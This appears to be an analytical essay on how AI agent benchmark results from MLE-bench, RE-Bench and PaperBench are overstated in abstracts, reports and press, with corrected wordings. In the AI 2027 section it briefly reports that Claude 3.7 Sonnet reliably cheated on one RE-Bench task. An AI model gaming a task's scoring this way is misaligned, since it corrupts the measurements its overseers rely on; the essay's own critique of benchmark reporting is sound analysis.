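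- MLE-bench counts failed submissions as losses. GPT-4o with AIDE beat the median in 14.4% of attempts, but only 54.9% of its attempts produced a valid submission. Among the valid ones, it beat the median about 26% of the time. Weco's results have a leaderboard place for every competition, so they contain no failures of this kind.
- The models differ. Weco used GPT-4 Turbo, which is missing from MLE-bench's main results. The 10% is an estimate for models of that period, and GPT-4o is newer.
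- The measures differ. Chan and colleagues describe Weco's claim as beating more than 50% of competitors, and answer it with how often an agent beats the median. These can be far apart. In Weco's tests, the agent AutoGPT beat 32.34% of competitors on average and never once beat the median. For AIDE, both measures happen to be about 50%, so the comparison still works.

Even with failed submissions excluded, GPT-4o's 26% is only about half of Weco's 50%, and the valid submissions probably came more often from easier competitions. So Chan and colleagues seem to be right that their set is harder. Weco's claim was true of the competitions it tested but not of Kaggle in general.

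### "Comparable with the top human AI scientists"

Jiang and colleagues write that AIDE did surprisingly well on RE-Bench and was "comparable with the top human AI scientists". They then list ten companies, research groups and universities, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Stanford.

The chart next to this sentence shows AIDE with o1-preview ahead of the human experts only for the first six hours, after which they caught up. Jiang and colleagues are more careful in their introduction, where they write that AIDE can outperform experts "in limited time windows". They also report that AIDE struggled with larger codebases and with improvements that took several steps. On the task of building an agent for Rust programming contests, it kept making small local patches instead of trying new strategies. So "comparable" is fair for an average over seven tasks at a total budget of around six to eight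 hours, but wrong for a longer budget.

"Top human AI scientists" is also an overstatement. METR's experts included graduate students and applicants for a job at METR, and a list of their employers and universities doesn't show that they were all among the best in their field.

Jiang and colleagues' description of the chart also obscures the number of attempts. They say it shows AIDE's average performance "over time" and credit AIDE's early lead to faster iteration, which suggests one agent working continuously. But METR can fill a budget with several short runs and keep the best, so part of the early lead probably comes from selecting the best run.

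### PaperBench's human baseline

The PaperBench abstract reports that models "do not yet outperform the human baseline". That baseline is the best of three attempts at each paper, while the agent's score is an average. Unlike most of the other errors, this one makes the agents look weaker. Starace and colleagues describe both scoring methods in the introduction, but someone reading only the abstract would probably assume the baseline was an ordinary participant's score.

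The PaperBench abstract also makes it easy to compare the wrong numbers. The only agent score it gives, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0%, comes directly before the sentence about humans. That score is for all 20 papers with a 12-hour limit, while the human score of 41.4%, which the abstract leaves out, is for three papers after 48 hours. A reader who compares the two could conclude that people did twice as well. On those three papers, o1 scored 26.6%, so the humans did about one and a half times as well.

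The plural "models" also overstates the evidence, because PaperBench compared only o1's extended 36-hour run with people. Claude had no such run, although it was the strongest model with the basic scaffold. o1 was also ahead of the humans early on, so the claim holds only for long time budgets.

The PaperBench abstract calls the human participants "top ML PhDs", a label that also covers people still working on a PhD. Four of the human attempts ran on a faster GPU than the agents had, because the standard one was unavailable. Starace and colleagues expect this made little difference, since they graded everything on the standard GPU.

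PaperBench also connects its result to RE-Bench, describing the pattern of agents starting ahead and then falling behind as "consistent with previous results". The comparison is fair, and the agreement is stronger evidence than the paper suggests, because the two benchmarks built their curves in opposite ways. RE-Bench favoured agents at short budgets by pooling their runs. PaperBench scored o1 by its average and humans by their best attempt, and o1 was still ahead at first. The agents' early lead therefore doesn't seem to depend on best-of-k, though its size and when it ends probably do.

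### RE-Bench in annual reports and the press

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) brought RE-Bench's comparison with experts to a wider audience. The report's main findings include the agents' fourfold lead at two hours and the experts' two-to-one lead at 32, and the longer discussion adds that the experts were already slightly ahead at eight hours. The number of attempts appears only in the chart, which has "score@k" in its title and an axis that defines the time budget as the time limit per run multiplied by the number of attempts. Someone who reads only the text would think that the agent and the expert each worked for a single two-hour session.

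"Four times" also sounds more impressive than it is, because the experts had achieved very little after two hours. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives the median human scores on five of the seven tasks as 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Four times 0.12 is about 0.5, which is below the eight-hour median. This is only a rough check, since Stanford HAI's ratio uses averages across all seven tasks.

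Stanford HAI's shorter summary, *AI Index 2025* (2025), keeps the two hours and the factor of four. Campus Technology's *Stanford 2025 AI Index Reveals Surge in Adoption, Investment, and Global Impact* (2025) reports that in some cases language agents "even outperformed humans on programming tasks under time constraints." That sentence omits the length of the time limit, the number of attempts and the fact that the experts won with more time. It also doesn't name RE-Bench, which is almost certainly the source. The sentence before it is about SWE-bench and two other tests, so a reader could easily think that agents had beaten programmers on SWE-bench.

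The agents led on RE-Bench because the time budget was short. "Under time constraints" is accurate but incomplete, and "in some cases" is a real qualification. Still, most people would take a time constraint as a handicap that the agents overcame.

### RE-Bench in the AI 2027 forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic described RE-Bench more carefully, in a more important forecast. The forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods starts by predicting when agents will saturate RE-Bench, meaning reach a very high score on it.

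The forecast states that the agents' scores are best-of-k with a 16-hour budget. It leaves out one task that METR judged too easy to win by luck with many runs. It also leaves out a task on designing a language model, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it and METR had not found a prompt that stopped it. The forecast defines saturation as an average of 1.5 on the remaining five tasks, which would beat about 95% of the human attempts. The best agent at the time scored about 0.6. A curve fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

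The comparison is still uneven, because the 1.5 comes from single eight-hour human attempts, while the agent curve allows 16 hours and takes the best of several runs. An agent could therefore reach 1.5 without matching a top expert in one attempt of the same length.

Lifland and Jurkovic treat best-of-k as part of a gap that agents would still have to close after saturating RE-Bench. On RE-Bench, an agent can check its score at any time and keep its best run, which it can't do on most real projects. They estimate how many months it would take, at the 2024 rate of progress, to get from agents that need this feedback to agents that can work without it.

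| Forecaster | Median gap | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 3 months | 0.5 to 18 months |
| Lifland | 6 months | 0.8 to 45 months |
| FutureSearch, a forecasting company | 18.3 months | 1.7 to 58 months |

Jurkovic's reasoning shows how rough these numbers are. He estimates that best-of-k is worth 4 to 8 months of progress on RE-Bench and makes up about a third of the feedback gap, which puts the whole gap at 12 to 24 months. He expects agents to have closed about half of it by then through other improvements. That leaves 6 to 12 months, yet his median is 3, a number he calls mostly intuitive.

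FutureSearch's forecasters have the best evidence for a larger gap. Agents on RE-Bench called the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts called it 3.4 times. Much of the agents' performance came from adjusting parameters and checking the result, so removing the function would probably hurt them far more than it would hurt people. The feedback gap is the largest of the seven gaps in FutureSearch's forecast.

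Repeating only the first half of this forecast, that AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench in 2026, leaves out the best-of-k scoring and all seven gaps. FutureSearch's own essay, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, also shortens the first half. It treats 1.5 as the score at which a model would match the best human "at these tasks", but omits the 16 hours and the repeated runs. The rest of the essay explains why the qualification "at these tasks" matters.

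### Seven tasks and a profession

FutureSearch argues that an AI system could saturate RE-Bench and still be very far from a superhuman coder. The tasks correspond to writing about 500 lines of code, which would take a skilled person about eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic agree that there is a long way to go after saturation. One of their later milestones is a month-long project that changes more than 20,000 lines in files totaling more than 500,000 lines.

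The same caution applies to newer scores. Claude Opus 4.6's 0.97 in Stanford AIMS Lab's list is a pass-or-fail score, so it can't be compared with the 1.5 in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, which uses the graded scale. The 0.97 could also be misread as near-complete mastery of AI research engineering.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gives some idea of what RE-Bench's seven short tasks with scoring functions leave out. In its two open-ended research projects, agents reviewed the literature, fixed their GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only for logistics and, after the main work was done, to extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. Human experts objected to a small training set with little justification, to writing so hedged that it obscured what the agents had done, and to a general conclusion drawn from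 examples. Two projects are too few to measure how often such problems occur, but these problems were in deciding what counts as good evidence, which the scoring function does for the agent on most RE-Bench tasks.

### Wording that keeps the conditions

Most of these claims need only one more clause to be accurate. The table sorts them by type of error.

| Claim | Type of error | Accurate wording |
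|---|---|---|
| o1-preview scores 34.1% on MLE-bench | k attempts read as one, and the grader's choice read as the agent's | In 34.1% of competitions, at least one of eight attempts would win a medal, if someone could tell which one |
| AIDE beats 51% of humans | Small task set read as a profession | AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo beat an average of 51% of teams in 16 tabular Kaggle competitions, ranging from 13% to 92% |
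| AIDE is comparable with top AI scientists | Small task set read as a profession, and k attempts read as one | On seven tasks, AIDE with o1-preview scored higher than METR's experts for total budgets of up to about six hours, and lower from eight hours on |
| Models do not yet outperform humans on PaperBench | k attempts read as one, on the human side | On three papers, o1 averaged 26.6%, and the best of three human attempts at each paper averaged 41.4% after 48 hours |
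| Agents outperform humans on programming tasks under time constraints | Small task set read as a profession, and k attempts read as one | On seven tasks, the best agents scored four times as high as experts with two hours in total, which an agent could split into several attempts, and experts were ahead by eight hours |
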